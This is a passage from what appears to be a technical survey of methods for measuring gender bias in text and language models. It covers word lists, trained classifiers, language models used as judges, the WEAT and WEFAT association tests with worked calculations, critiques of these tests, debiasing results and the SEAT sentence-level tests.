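Quotation is harder to handle, because word lists can't make the distinction linguists draw between using a word and mentioning it. A story may have a villain who says that girls can't be brave and a heroine who proves him wrong. Counterspeech, which argues against a harmful claim, often has to mention the claim. Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, found that even the language models of the time confused use with mention and misclassified counterspeech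 as hate speech or misinformation. Prompts that taught the models the distinction reduced these errors.

Many words also have several senses. "Warm" may describe a blanket. Bartl and Leavy (2022) note in *Towards Lexical Gender Inference* that a "colt" is either a young male horse or a pistol. "Master" once meant a man in charge of a household and can now mean a university degree.

Gendered terms can also refer to someone other than the main person in a text. *Towards Fair Rankings* (Mousavian, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a passage about a nine-year-old patient who comes to a clinic with "his mother". A word-list method scored the passage as balanced because it contained both male and female terms, although the patient is a boy.

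If a text has no pronouns, the tester may have to infer gender from a name. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) reports that two commercial tools that do this disagreed on 3.48% of English names and 13.16% of Persian ones. In a manual check of 200 Persian names, one tool was right 95% of the time and the other 86%. Errors of this size could matter a great deal in a study meant to detect a difference of a few percent.

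### Stereotypes without listed words

Stańczak and Augenstein point out that lexicons are limited to known words. *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?* (Wan and Chang, 2024) shows two biographies that differ clearly in how much agency they give the person but contain no words from the agentic or communal lists.

Wan and Chang tested how often word lists fail to label agentic and communal sentences correctly. They built a collection of 3,724 sentences by having GPT-3.5 rewrite sentences from biographies in an agentic and a communal version, and two annotators checked the labels. Matching words from the lists gave the right label for 46.65% of the test sentences, while a classifier trained on the collection reached 91.69%.

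The comparison favours the classifier, because its training and test sentences came from the same source and shared GPT-3.5's style. Every sentence also had to be agentic or communal, so a sentence without a listed word presumably counted as an error for the word list. This would explain why the list did worse than a coin toss. The low score is therefore mainly evidence of poor recall, and it doesn't mean the list's matches were usually wrong.

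The classifier has a related weakness in ordinary text. It has to label every sentence agentic or communal, but many sentences, such as "She was born in Leeds", are neither. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) used the classifier to calculate the share of agentic sentences in essays about men and about women that students wrote with help from a language model.

### Lexicon against classifier

*Detecting Gender Stereotypes* (Cryan, Tang and colleagues, 2020) is the main direct comparison of the two approaches for gender stereotypes. Classifiers trained on labelled texts were more accurate than the graded lexicon described earlier.

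Cryan and colleagues asked online workers to find articles about a man or a woman and to label whether each description fitted or contradicted common stereotypes. Jeyaraj and Delany, who later reused the data, count 4,550 texts, a quarter in each of the four combinations of gender and label. The texts range from 14 to more than 45,000 characters. Each label reflects the view of the worker who submitted the text, so the workers' judgements may explain some of the disagreement between a method and the labels.

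These labels depend on both the description and the person's gender. "Assertive" fits the stereotype in a text about a man and contradicts it in a text about a woman. A lexicon gives the word the same masculine score in both cases, so the tester has to identify the person's gender separately. A classifier can learn how the description and gender combine from examples, and it can also use words that aren't on any trait list.

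Jeyaraj and Delany's work supports this explanation. They trained BERT, an older model, on Cryan and colleagues' texts and examined which words most influenced its decisions. Adjectives and verbs had more influence than their share of the text would suggest, but trait lexicons such as Cryan's consist mainly of adjectives. BERT correctly classified "She liked to bake cookies and pies all day" as a stereotype, and the most influential words were "she", "liked" and "bake".

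BERT still made many mistakes. Its recall, averaged over the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped texts, was 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing. It classified "She is outside doing yard work" as a stereotype, although the sentence contradicts one. Having the whole sentence as input evidently did not ensure that BERT related the activity to the person's gender.

### Language models as judges

Newer language models can label text without special training, and several recent studies have compared their labels with people's. Mousavian and colleagues did so for search results, using a word-list score as a baseline. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Their two collections were Grep-BiasIR, an existing set of 708 documents, and MSMGenderBias, a set of 893 passages that online workers labelled as biased towards men, biased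 towards women or neutral.

| Method | Grep-BiasIR | MSMGenderBias |
|---|---|---|
| Word list | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o, best prompt | 0.86 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o, worst prompt | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, best prompt | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, worst prompt | 0.61 | 0.22 |

The language models did much better than the word list on Grep-BiasIR, but on MSMGenderBias only four of the 16 combinations of model and prompt beat it. A tester without human labels would not know which prompt to choose, so the best results overstate how well a language model would do in practice. The tasks also differed slightly, since the word list only separated neutral passages from the rest.

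Neither collection is a good test of detecting stereotypes. The annotators of Grep-BiasIR relied on gendered words in the documents, which suggests that a better list or cut-off could have scored higher. For MSMGenderBias, the instructions to the language models mentioned the frequency of words such as "she" and "he", and the workers received similar guidance. The models' instructions also included a passage about how hard being a mother can be as an example of text classified as female. The MSMGenderBias labels therefore partly measure which gender a passage is about.

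*From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) compares language models' labels with human ones. Four people labelled 100 narratives from a test of gender bias in models that handle both images and text. Two language models agreed with the majority label in 78% and 80% of cases on stereotyping, and in 82% and 86% on how the narrative allocated status. Both agreed in only about 70% of cases on who the main character was.

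A much newer model still raises many false alarms. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) tested how well GPT-5.6 Terra identified sexism in comments in several Arabic dialects. Given the annotators' definition of sexism and no examples, the model had a recall of 88.5% and a precision of 68%, so about a third of the comments it flagged were not sexist according to most annotators. With a gender-neutral definition, precision fell to 65%, and 22 of the 115 false alarms that occurred only with that definition were criticism of men. People wrote these comments, and sexism is narrower than gender bias, but the result shows that a judge's errors depend partly on how the tester defines the task.

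People don't always agree on the right label. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) analysed human labels of sexism in social media posts and found that annotators' demographic characteristics explained nearly 8% of the variation. Even experts can be inconsistent. Doughman and Khreich give a sentence about a "kid-friendly" event for working mothers as an example of a stereotype about social roles, but list it under stereotypes about behaviour in their summary table.

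### Repairing word lists

The main argument for word lists is that anyone can inspect them. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) describes matching against a lexicon as interpretable and technically simple. When a list flags a sentence, the tester can see which word triggered the match and remove a bad entry. A classifier's mistakes are harder to trace. Jeyaraj and Delany, for example, needed extra analysis to find the words that influenced BERT.

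*Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (Görge, Gannamaneni and colleagues, 2025) points out bad entries in some published word lists, which treat "nurse" as a female term and include animal pairs such as "cow" and "bull". A list that counts "nurse" as female builds in the stereotype it should help detect. Görge and colleagues instead use a language model to help generate lists, with fixed rules and validation steps.

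Bartl and Leavy used dictionaries to automate the search for gendered nouns. Their program looks up a word in Merriam-Webster, WordNet and Dictionary.com and reads the first 20 words of each of the first four definitions. It counts how often terms from five pairs appear, such as "woman" and "man" or "wife" and "husband". If a dictionary's definitions contain more feminine than masculine terms, the program labels the word feminine for that dictionary, and a tie makes it neutral. It then combines the three labels by vote. Separate rules deal with endings such as "-man", because WordNet defines "businessman" as a person engaged in business.

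The program correctly classified 87% of 134 nouns with a known gender status and 84% of 515 nouns from Wikipedia articles. The second figure is the better estimate of the program's accuracy, because Bartl and Leavy had tuned it on the first set. However, the second set included only nouns that at least one dictionary had marked as gendered, so the 84% doesn't apply to nouns in general.

| Word | Program's label | Likely reason |
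|---|---|---|
| nurse, soprano | Feminine | The definitions mention women |
| crew | Masculine | One definition refers to a "team of men" in a rowing boat |
| pope | Neutral | The definitions take the gender for granted |
| widow | Neutral | "Woman" and "husband" cancel out in WordNet |

The mistake with "nurse" is the same one that Görge and colleagues found in handmade lists, so automatically generated lists still need to be checked. Even a perfect list of gendered nouns would give the two sentences about senators the same score. Bartl and Leavy's accuracy figures are for deciding whether a word states gender, which is much easier than deciding whether a sentence is biased.

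Other researchers have tried to improve recall by adding words. Nicolas, Bai and Fiske, in *Comprehensive stereotype content dictionaries using a semi-automated method*, used WordNet and word embeddings to expand lists of stereotype words. The new lists covered more than 80% of the stereotypes that people gave in their own words about American social groups, compared with 20% for words taken directly from the research literature. A longer list can also match more harmless sentences, which may lower precision.

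Expanding a word list by embedding similarity also requires human checking. Doughman and Khreich started with 86 words from a United Nations guide, such as "chairman". For each word, they took the 100 words with the most similar static embeddings, which gave 8,600 candidates. After they filtered these and an annotator checked the remainder, the list had grown to only 145 words.

### Restricting the comparison

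A tester can also accept a list's errors and cancel many of them by comparing outputs from matched prompts, known as counterfactual pairs, like those for the bedtime stories. Suppose stories about daughters contain 10 truly stereotyped words per 1,000, stories about sons contain 5, and the list raises 20 false alarms per 1,000 words in both. The counts are then 30 and 25. The difference is still 5, but the ratio falls from 2 to 1.2. Equal false alarms can't create a gap between the genders, but they make a real one look proportionally smaller. If many of the agency words in Muthukumarana and colleagues' stories were false alarms of this kind, the difference they found is an underestimate.

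Differences in neutral gendered terms cancel out only if the tester counts each pair as one entry. A story about a daughter naturally contains "she" where a story about a son contains "he", so a list of female terms alone will always show a difference. Counting "she" and "he" together removes it. If the tester also combines "husband" and "wife", a remaining difference could be informative, because it would mean the model mentions a spouse more often for one gender.

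Swapping the gender in a finished text is harder than changing one word in a prompt. *Gender Bias in BERT* (2023) compiled 685 gender terms for this purpose and found that some, such as "guy", had no suitable counterpart, while others had meanings unrelated to gender. Pairing terms also does not improve recall, because a word list still misses words it does not include, such as "Fachkraft" in Leininger and colleagues' résumés.

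For rewriting tasks, a model's output can be compared with the original text. In *ProText*, Kotek, Bowler and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash to rewrite 640 short texts in a journalistic or humorous style. They counted gendered words only when a model had introduced a gendered pronoun or changed a person's gender, so a "mother" already in the text did not count. The models got the gender wrong in fewer than 5% of cases when the original used "he" or "she" for a person, but when it used "they" or no pronoun, the models often added "he" or "she" in line with the stereotype for the person's occupation or title.

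In one of the originals, a social worker of unstated gender visits to discuss changes to a grandmother's house. In Gemini's version, the social worker is a "nice lady", and the text refers to "her presence". The original already contained "her", where it meant the grandmother, so comparing the two lists of words would not be enough to detect the change. Kotek and colleagues used a language model to grade the rewrites and checked the results by hand.

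## Association tests on word vectors: WEAT

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) examines word vectors, whereas the methods described so far examine sentences written by a model or a person. WEAT therefore doesn't depend on finding a biased sentence. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced it in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (*Science*, 2017). They tested whether a program trained only on ordinary text would reproduce associations that psychologists had measured in people with the Implicit Association Test (IAT).

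### The calculation

Let X and Y be the two sets of target words, and A and B the two sets of attribute words. In the test of gender and careers, the targets are eight male names, such as "John" and "Kevin", and eight female names, such as "Amy" and "Lisa". The attributes are eight career words, such as "salary" and "office", and eight family words, such as "children" and "wedding". The calculation has four steps:

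1. For each target word w, take its average cosine similarity to the words in A and subtract its average similarity to the words in B. The result is the word's association.
2. Add up the associations of the words in X and subtract those of the words in Y. This gives the test statistic, S.
3. Pool the targets, split them into two equal sets in every possible way, and recalculate S for each split. The p-value is the share of splits with a greater S than the original sets.
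4. Take the difference between the two sets' mean associations and divide it by the standard deviation over all targets. This gives the effect size, d.

In symbols:

s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

S(X, Y, A, B) = Σ s(x, A, B) − Σ s(y, A, B)

p = share of splits (Xᵢ, Yᵢ) for which S(Xᵢ, Yᵢ, A, B) > S(X, Y, A, B)

d = [mean of s(x, A, B) over X − mean of s(y, A, B) over Y] / [standard deviation of s(w, A, B) over X and Y together]

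Step 3 is called a permutation test. Caliskan and colleagues describe it as shuffling the attribute words, but their formula splits the target words, and later studies follow the formula.

Suppose a test has two male names with associations of 0.10 and 0.06, and two female names with associations of −0.02 and −0.06. A real test would need many more names. A positive number means that a name is more similar to the career words. The means are 0.08 and −0.04, so the difference is 0.12. The standard deviation of all four numbers is 0.063, so d is 0.12 / 0.063, or about 1.90.

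Four targets allow only six splits:

| First set | Second set | S |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.06 (the original split) | −0.02, −0.06 | 0.24 |
| 0.10, −0.02 | 0.06, −0.06 | 0.08 |
| 0.10, −0.06 | 0.06, −0.02 | 0.00 |
| 0.06, −0.02 | 0.10, −0.06 | 0.00 |
| 0.06, −0.06 | 0.10, −0.02 | −0.08 |
| −0.02, −0.06 | 0.10, 0.06 | −0.24 |

No split has a greater S than the original, so the formula gives p = 0, even though one split in six would produce the same result by chance. A safer rule also counts the original split, which gives p = 1/6, or about 0.17. Under that rule, a test with four targets can never reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Eight names in each set allow 12,870 splits, which is enough for a meaningful p-value. With 25 words in each set, there are over 100 trillion splits, so testers use a random sample.

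### What the effect size measures

Dividing all four associations in the example by ten gives a difference of 0.012 and a standard deviation of 0.0063, so d is still 1.90. The effect size therefore measures the difference between the two sets of targets relative to the spread of the associations, not its absolute size.

For target sets of equal size, d also cannot exceed 2. Let D be the difference between the two means. Each mean is then D/2 away from the overall mean, and the variance over all targets (the square of the standard deviation) has two parts:

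variance = (D/2)² + average variance within the sets

In the example this is 0.0036 + 0.0004 = 0.0040. The second part can't be negative, so the standard deviation is at least D/2, and d is at most D / (D/2) = 2. It reaches 2 only when the words within each set all have the same association. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) prove the same limit in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings* and point out that a tester can therefore raise d by choosing more uniform words, even if the sets were already perfectly separate.

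Researchers often interpret d using the conventional thresholds for Cohen's d, a common effect size in psychology, where 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. However, Cohen's d usually divides by the variation within the groups, and it has no upper limit. In the example, Cohen's d would be 0.12 / 0.02 = 6. The two measures are close for small effects but diverge as WEAT's d approaches 2.

Studies also differ in how they calculate the standard deviation. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) uses the sample version, which divides by one less than the number of targets. This lowers d in the example from 1.90 to 1.64, but with 16 targets it would lower d by only about 3%.

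### Gender associations in web text

Caliskan and colleagues applied WEAT to GloVe, a set of static embeddings that other researchers had trained on 840 billion tokens of web text. Each vector has 300 numbers, derived from how often words occur within ten words of each other. The table shows the three gender tests alongside the IAT studies that they imitate:

| Targets | Attributes | WEAT d | WEAT p | IAT d | People in the IAT study |
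|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names | Career and family | 1.81 | 0.001 or less | 0.72 | 39,000 |
| Maths and arts | Male and female terms | 1.06 | 0.018 | 0.82 | 28,000 |
| Science and arts | Male and female terms | 1.24 | 0.01 or less | 1.47 | 91 |

All three results are in the same direction as in people, as are those of the other seven tests, on subjects such as race and age. A second embedding gave similar results. But Caliskan and colleagues chose associations that IAT studies had already found, so the experiment could not show how often WEAT indicates an association that people do not have.

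Caliskan and colleagues stress that effect sizes in WEAT and the IAT are not comparable. An IAT study measures people, and its d depends on how much their reaction times vary. In WEAT, the "subjects" are words, and d depends on how much the associations of 16 names vary within one embedding. Recruiting more people makes an IAT estimate more precise, while WEAT's d stays the same unless the words or the vectors change. The value of 1.81 therefore doesn't mean that GloVe is two and a half times as biased as the people who scored 0.72. The order of the effects also differs, since careers gave the largest effect in WEAT and the smallest in the IAT.

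### WEFAT, the occupation test

Some associations in an embedding match facts about the world. To study these, Caliskan and colleagues developed the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT), which scores each word separately:

score(w) = [mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B] / [standard deviation of cos(w, x) over A and B together]

Here A contains female terms and B male terms, and the standard deviation is taken over the attribute words. A regression tests whether the score predicts a real-world quantity. For 50 occupations, the score's correlation with women's share of US workers in each occupation in 2015 was 0.90. For names that both men and women have, its correlation with women's share of people with each name in the 1990 census was 0.84.

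An embedding can therefore contain fairly accurate information about who does which job. This makes it harder to call a male association for "engineer" a bias, because the association may partly reflect the workforce. But a high correlation doesn't mean that the embedding gets the size of the gender differences right. If every occupation's score were twice as far from zero, the correlation would still be 0.90. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, 2023) cites earlier evidence that text greatly exaggerates the real gender differences between occupations. An accurate association can also cause harm if a program uses it to judge an individual applicant.

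### Does WEAT overestimate bias?

Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, argue that WEAT systematically overestimates bias. Their first argument is about how often the attribute words occur in the training text. For word2vec, another widely used static embedding, it goes like this:

1. Training makes the dot product of two vectors (the top of the cosine fraction) reflect how often the two words occur together, relative to how common each one is.
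2. If "door" occurs equally often with "man" and "woman" in this relative sense, its dot products with the two words are equal. Ethayarajh and colleagues call such a word unbiased.
3. Cosine similarity divides each dot product by the lengths of the vectors.
4. The length of a word's vector depends on how frequent the word is.
5. If "man" and "woman" differ in frequency, the equal dot products therefore become unequal cosines, and "door" appears to have a gender.

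For example, suppose the vector for "door" has a length of 2 and a dot product of 6 with the vectors for both "man" and "woman". If the vector for "man" has a length of 5 and the one for "woman" a length of 4, the cosines are 6/10 = 0.60 and 6/8 = 0.75. WEAT would then give "door" a female association that comes only from the difference in length between the "man" and "woman" vectors.

The proof assumes that the vectors reproduce the word statistics exactly, which real embeddings do only approximately. Ethayarajh and colleagues also concede that the problem often has little effect in gender tests, because pairs such as "man" and "woman" are about equally frequent in most text. The problem may matter more in the test of names and careers, where the attribute words do not form such pairs. However, a difference in frequency can also hide a real association, and part of the error cancels when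 WEAT subtracts one target set from the other. So although the argument shows that WEAT can report bias where there is none, it does not establish that the scores for GloVe are too high.

Their second argument is about very small sets. With one word in each target set, the standard deviation is exactly half the difference between the two associations, so d is always 2 or −2, however small the difference is. By choosing suitable attribute words, Ethayarajh and colleagues could make "door" look more male or more female than "curtain":

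| Attribute words | S | d | p | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "masculine" and "feminine" | 0.021 | 2.0 | 0.0 | "door" is more male |
| "woman" and "man" | 0.071 | 2.0 | 0.0 | "door" is more female |

The p-values of zero have the same cause as in the four-name example. Two target words allow only two splits, so counting the original split would give p = 0.5. This is a good reason to reject tests with very few words, but it has little bearing on tests with eight words per set. *ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) treats eight words as the minimum for representing a concept.

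Ethayarajh and colleagues propose a different measure, the relational inner product association (RIPA). It takes the dot product of a word's vector with a single gender direction, calculated from word pairs such as "man" and "woman", and does not divide by the length of the word's vector. RIPA can also estimate how gendered a word is in the training text, which allows a comparison with the embedding. In word2vec vectors trained on Wikipedia, 200 randomly chosen neutral words were on average no more gendered than in the text (0.119 against 0.125). For 68 stereotyped words, such as "nurse", the average was higher in the embedding (0.450) than in the text (0.253).

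### Choosing the words

In the example with four names, replacing the male name at 0.06 with one at −0.04 lowers d from 1.90 to 1.12. A single word affects d less in larger sets, but two researchers may choose entirely different sets for the same concept.

*Bad Seeds* (Antoniak and Mimno, 2021) collected 178 word sets from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused sets from earlier work, often without checking that the words suited the new text. Some sets already contained an association that a researcher might want to test. One for domestic work included "mom", and one for ugliness included "fat" and "wrinkled". A set of unpleasant words included "cancer", which may occur more often in text about some groups for reasons unrelated to prejudice.

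To see how much the choice of word set matters, Antoniak and Mimno trained embeddings on two collections of book reviews, one of romance novels and one of history and biography. They then measured how similar six published sets of female words were to a set of unpleasant words. The sets ranged from plain terms such as "woman" and "she" to a list of occupations and roles that included "nanny" and "socialite". All six gave similar results in the romance reviews, but the results varied widely in the history and biography reviews. A researcher's conclusion about which genre portrays women more negatively would therefore depend on the set used.

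The standard gender sets also did well when Antoniak and Mimno measured how far apart two sets lie in a ranking of the whole vocabulary along the direction between them. On a scale from 0 to 1, career and family words scored 0.93, and a pair of female and male sets scored 0.91. Two sets of surnames meant to represent Black and White Americans scored only 0.05, partly because both contained "Harris" and "Robinson". The career and family sets are therefore clearly distinct, but this doesn't show that they are the best words for the purpose.

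WEAT's p-value does not account for the choice of words, because the permutation test only reshuffles the chosen target words and leaves the attribute words unchanged. Antoniak and Mimno recommend repeating a test with alternative word sets and publishing every set in full. *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar-Postwar Transition* (2025) partly does this by randomly resampling both the subject words and the gender words and recalculating the score each time. This shows how much the result depends on individual words in the original list, but not how other words would have affected it.

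Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak object to the averaging itself. The test of names and careers uses 256 cosine similarities but reduces them to 16 averages before estimating uncertainty. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak instead model the individual similarities and include control lists of neutral words for comparison. For the short word lists typical of such studies, the resulting uncertainty ranges were wide, and there was usually no strong reason to claim a systematic bias.

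Their simulation is less convincing. They generated random similarities for 16 targets, with no built-in bias, and report that about 38% of the samples had an effect at least as extreme as the d of 1.27 in their example. If the similarities are independent, as described, the share should be below 1% under standard theory. The case for using control words and larger lists doesn't depend on this figure.

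### Different patterns behind one score

The effect size d only compares the two target sets with each other. A d of 1.81 for names and careers means that male names are more strongly associated with careers, relative to family, than female names are. Both sets could still be closer to the family words than to the career words, as long as the female names were more so.

Wolfe and colleagues developed the Multilevel Embedding Association Test (ML-EAT) to distinguish such cases. The first level is the ordinary WEAT score. The second tests each target set separately, for example, whether male names are significantly closer to career words or to family words. Each of the two target sets can lean towards one attribute, the other or neither, so there are nine possible patterns. The third level reports the average similarities themselves.

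Wolfe and colleagues applied ML-EAT to the original tests on GloVe. The table gives the average similarities for the gender tests, and the last column but one shows the difference between the target sets' mean associations, calculated from these rounded figures:

| Attributes | First target set | Second target set | Difference | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career / family | Male names: 0.18 / 0.16 | Female names: 0.09 / 0.23 | 0.16 | 1.81 |
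| Male / female terms | Maths: 0.10 / 0.09 | Arts: 0.23 / 0.24 | 0.02 | 1.05 |
| Male / female terms | Science: 0.15 / 0.11 | Arts: 0.22 / 0.22 | 0.04 | 1.23 |

The difference is about eight times as large for careers as for maths, but the effect size d is less than twice as large. The maths result comes from differences of 0.01 in average similarity, and neither the maths words nor the arts words were significantly associated with one gender. In the science test, the science words were significantly associated with the male terms, but the arts words were not significantly associated with either gender.

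In the career test, female names leaned significantly towards family, while male names leaned towards neither attribute. Careers still play a part, since male names are twice as similar to the career words as female names are (0.18 against 0.09), but this shows only when the two name sets are compared with each other. The second level also has just eight words per attribute set, so it can easily miss a real but modest association.

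Only in the tests of flowers and insects and of instruments and weapons did each target set lean towards a different attribute. None of the tests on social groups showed this pattern, although people usually infer it from a WEAT score. In the age test, for example, the names of young and old people were both closer to pleasant words than to unpleasant ones, but the difference was larger for young people's names.

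The difference matters when researchers use WEAT to track stereotypes over time. Wolfe and colleagues ran the maths and arts test on embeddings trained on books from each decade since the 1810s. From the 1940s onwards, neither maths nor arts was significantly associated with either gender in any decade. Yet the ordinary score fell to 0.07 around 1960 and rose to 1.25 in the 1990s, which could be mistaken for the return of an old stereotype.

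Wolfe and colleagues nevertheless defend the ordinary score. They consider its sensitivity to small differences an advantage and note that its results often agree with those of human tests. They recommend reporting the other two levels with it.

Researchers still sometimes read too much into d. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applies WEAT to 20 agentic and 20 communal job postings, using two recent embedding models, and finds d between 1.01 and 1.45. It infers that the communal postings must be closer to female terms than to male ones. That doesn't follow, because a positive d only means that the agentic postings lean further towards the male terms than the communal ones do. The study also plots each posting's association, which is the right evidence for the claim.

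A score of zero is just as ambiguous. Suppose each target set contains one word with an association of 0.10 and one with −0.10. Both means are then zero, so d is zero, even though all four words have a gender association. If all four words had the same association, d would be 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. Schröder and colleagues conclude that WEAT can confirm that a particular stereotype exists but can't show that an embedding is free of bias.

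### Gender information that survives debiasing

The same problem affects attempts to remove bias from embeddings. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined two such attempts. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues altered already trained word2vec vectors in 2016, and Jieyu Zhao and colleagues changed the training of GloVe in 2018. Both methods greatly reduced the bias of supposedly neutral words along the direction from "she" to "he", the measure their developers used.

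Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 most male and 500 most female words according to the original vectors, leaving out words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They had a program sort the debiased vectors into two groups without telling it anything about gender. They also trained a classifier to predict the original gender association from the debiased vectors of 1,000 words and tested it on 4,000 others:

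| | word2vec, before | word2vec, debiased | GloVe, before | GloVe, debiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier correct | 98.3% | 88.9% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

Guessing would give 50%. The methods had moved "nurse" away from explicitly female words, but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver", which had moved in the same way. The words had kept most of their similarity to each other, so their old gender associations were easy to recover.

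Not all of this information is prejudice. The most female words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", which the lists of gendered words did not exclude despite their obvious connection with women. The experiment shows that gender information remained, which is a broader category than stereotypes.

WEAT still detected associations in both debiased embeddings. Gonen and Goldberg repeated the three gender tests on each, and all six p-values were below 0.05, although one only just (0.047). For the maths and science tests, they used male and female names instead of terms such as "girl" and "brother", because the debiasing methods had dealt with those terms directly. A test that uses the same words as the debiasing method can therefore miss associations that a test using names would detect.

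Ethayarajh and colleagues partly defend debiasing. They prove that, under idealised conditions, removing the gender direction has the same effect as training on text that is unbiased with respect to the word pairs that define that direction. The proof covers only those pairs, and not a pair such as "policeman" and "policewoman" if the difference between their vectors has another direction. This limit may explain why so much gender information remained after debiasing.

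### Correcting for crowded vectors

Cosine similarity works best when vectors point in many different directions. In many embeddings, the vectors cluster in a narrow range of directions, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated words look similar. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) measured the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen vectors. It was 0.06 in word2vec, 0.19 in a smaller version of GloVe than the one Caliskan and colleagues used, and 0.997 in GPT-2, which produces contextual embeddings.

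Ono and colleagues correct for this with a method called whitening. They subtract the average vector μ from each vector x and then rescale the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction:

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much the vectors vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. Ono and colleagues estimate μ and Σ from up to 100,000 samples of the model's vocabulary or of Wikipedia text, then run WEAT on the new vectors z.

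Applying the correction to the ten original tests on seven models gave 70 results, of which twelve lost statistical significance and ten gained it. On static embeddings, the test of names and careers barely changed, with d going from 1.89 to 1.81 on word2vec and from 1.72 to 1.63 on GloVe. But the results for maths and science on word2vec were no longer significant. The career association therefore looks robust, while the maths and science associations depend more on the embedding and the method. In GPT-2, the maths result changed sign, from −0.58 to 0.69, although neither value was significant.

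The corrected score is not always better. Ono and colleagues also checked how well cosine similarity matched people's ratings of how related two words are. Whitening improved the match considerably for GPT-2, raising the correlation on one set of word pairs from 0.26 to 0.62. For word2vec the changes were small, and the match became slightly worse on two of the three tests. The loss of significance for maths and science on word2vec is therefore hard to interpret. Ono and colleagues recommend reporting scores from before and after the correction. They have not yet tested how much the results depend on the text used to estimate the correction.

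## Association tests on sentences and larger models: SEAT and its successors

WEAT needs one vector for each word, but a contextual model computes a new one each time a word appears, so "Katie" has one vector in "This is Katie" and another in "I met Katie at work". The model also computes a separate vector at each of its layers, the successive stages of processing, and the smallest version of GPT-2 has 12 layers. A tester therefore has to choose which sentence, layer and token to take the vector from, and these choices can reverse the result.

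### One vector per sentence

May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, proposed the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). It has three steps:

1. Put each target and attribute word into several templates that add almost no meaning, such as "This is Katie", "Katie is here" and "The person's name is Katie".
2. Run each sentence through the model and reduce the result to one vector.
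3. Apply the WEAT formulas to the sentence vectors.

Because the templates are nearly empty, the vector should reflect little besides the inserted word. The second step depends on the model. For GPT, the 2018 forerunner of GPT-2, May and colleagues used the vector of the last token. For ELMo, a 2018 model that reads text in both directions, they averaged the vectors of all tokens. For BERT, they used the vector of the special marker that the model places at the start of every sentence. Combining or selecting token vectors in this way is called pooling.

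May and colleagues tested seven encoders, models that turn a sentence into a vector. The simplest averages the GloVe vectors of the words. They ran the original WEAT tests and also tested for a double bind that Madeline Heilman and colleagues had found in 2004. When a woman clearly succeeds in a typically male job, people consider her less likable than a man in the same position, and when her success is uncertain, they consider her less competent. For likability, the test compares sentences such as "Amy is an engineer with superior technical skills" with ones such as "The engineer is abrasive". For competence, the first sentence is just "Amy is an engineer". A control version puts the same names and adjectives into the near-empty templates.

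Because they ran so many tests, May and colleagues applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With *n* tests, the smallest has to be at or below 0.01/*n*, the next at or below 0.01/(*n* − 1), and so on until one fails. In the table, one star marks an effect size that is significant at 0.01, and two stars mark one that also passes the correction:

| Test | Averaged GloVe | InferSent | GenSen | Universal Sentence Encoder | ELMo | GPT | BERT |
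|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career and family, single words | 1.81* | 1.78* | 1.84* | 0.02 | −0.45 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Career and family, templates | 1.74** | 1.69** | 1.63** | 0.83** | −0.38 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| Competence, templates | 0.79** | 0.57* | 0.83** | 0.25 | −0.15 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Competence, engineer sentences | 0.84 | 1.42* | 1.03 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.17* |
| Likability, templates | 0.69* | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.32 | −0.45 | −0.20 | −0.35 |
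| Likability, engineer sentences | 0.51 | 1.33* | 0.05 | 0.48 | −0.90 | −0.87 | 0.99 |

The older encoders had strong career associations, while ELMo, GPT and BERT had no significant ones. The only double bind results that stayed significant after correction were for competence in the near-empty templates, which don't mention engineers.

That last result may be partly due to the small number of sentences. The names can be split in only 12,870 ways, so p cannot fall below about 0.00008. The correction covered every test on every model, including variants, so its threshold was probably lower than that. This would explain why even an effect size of 1.84, close to the maximum of 2, was not significant after correction. The engineer sentences have the same problem, since there is only one for each name. With eight templates, the same names give 64 sentences per set and far more possible splits.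 But sentences that share a name are not independent evidence, so the p-values for the template tests are too small.

### Warning signs

The maths/arts and science/arts tests should give similar results, because both contrast a technical field with the arts. Averaged GloVe vectors had a p-value of 0.00001 in both sentence tests. BERT's p-values were 0.00001 for maths and 0.14 for science, and GPT's were 0.89 for maths and 0.0001 for science.

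May and colleagues suggest that the templates may carry more meaning than they appear to, or that cosine similarity may be a poor measure for these models. Ono and colleagues later measured extreme crowding in GPT-2's vectors, which supports the second explanation. Either way, sentences that represent one concept to a reader may not represent that concept in the model.

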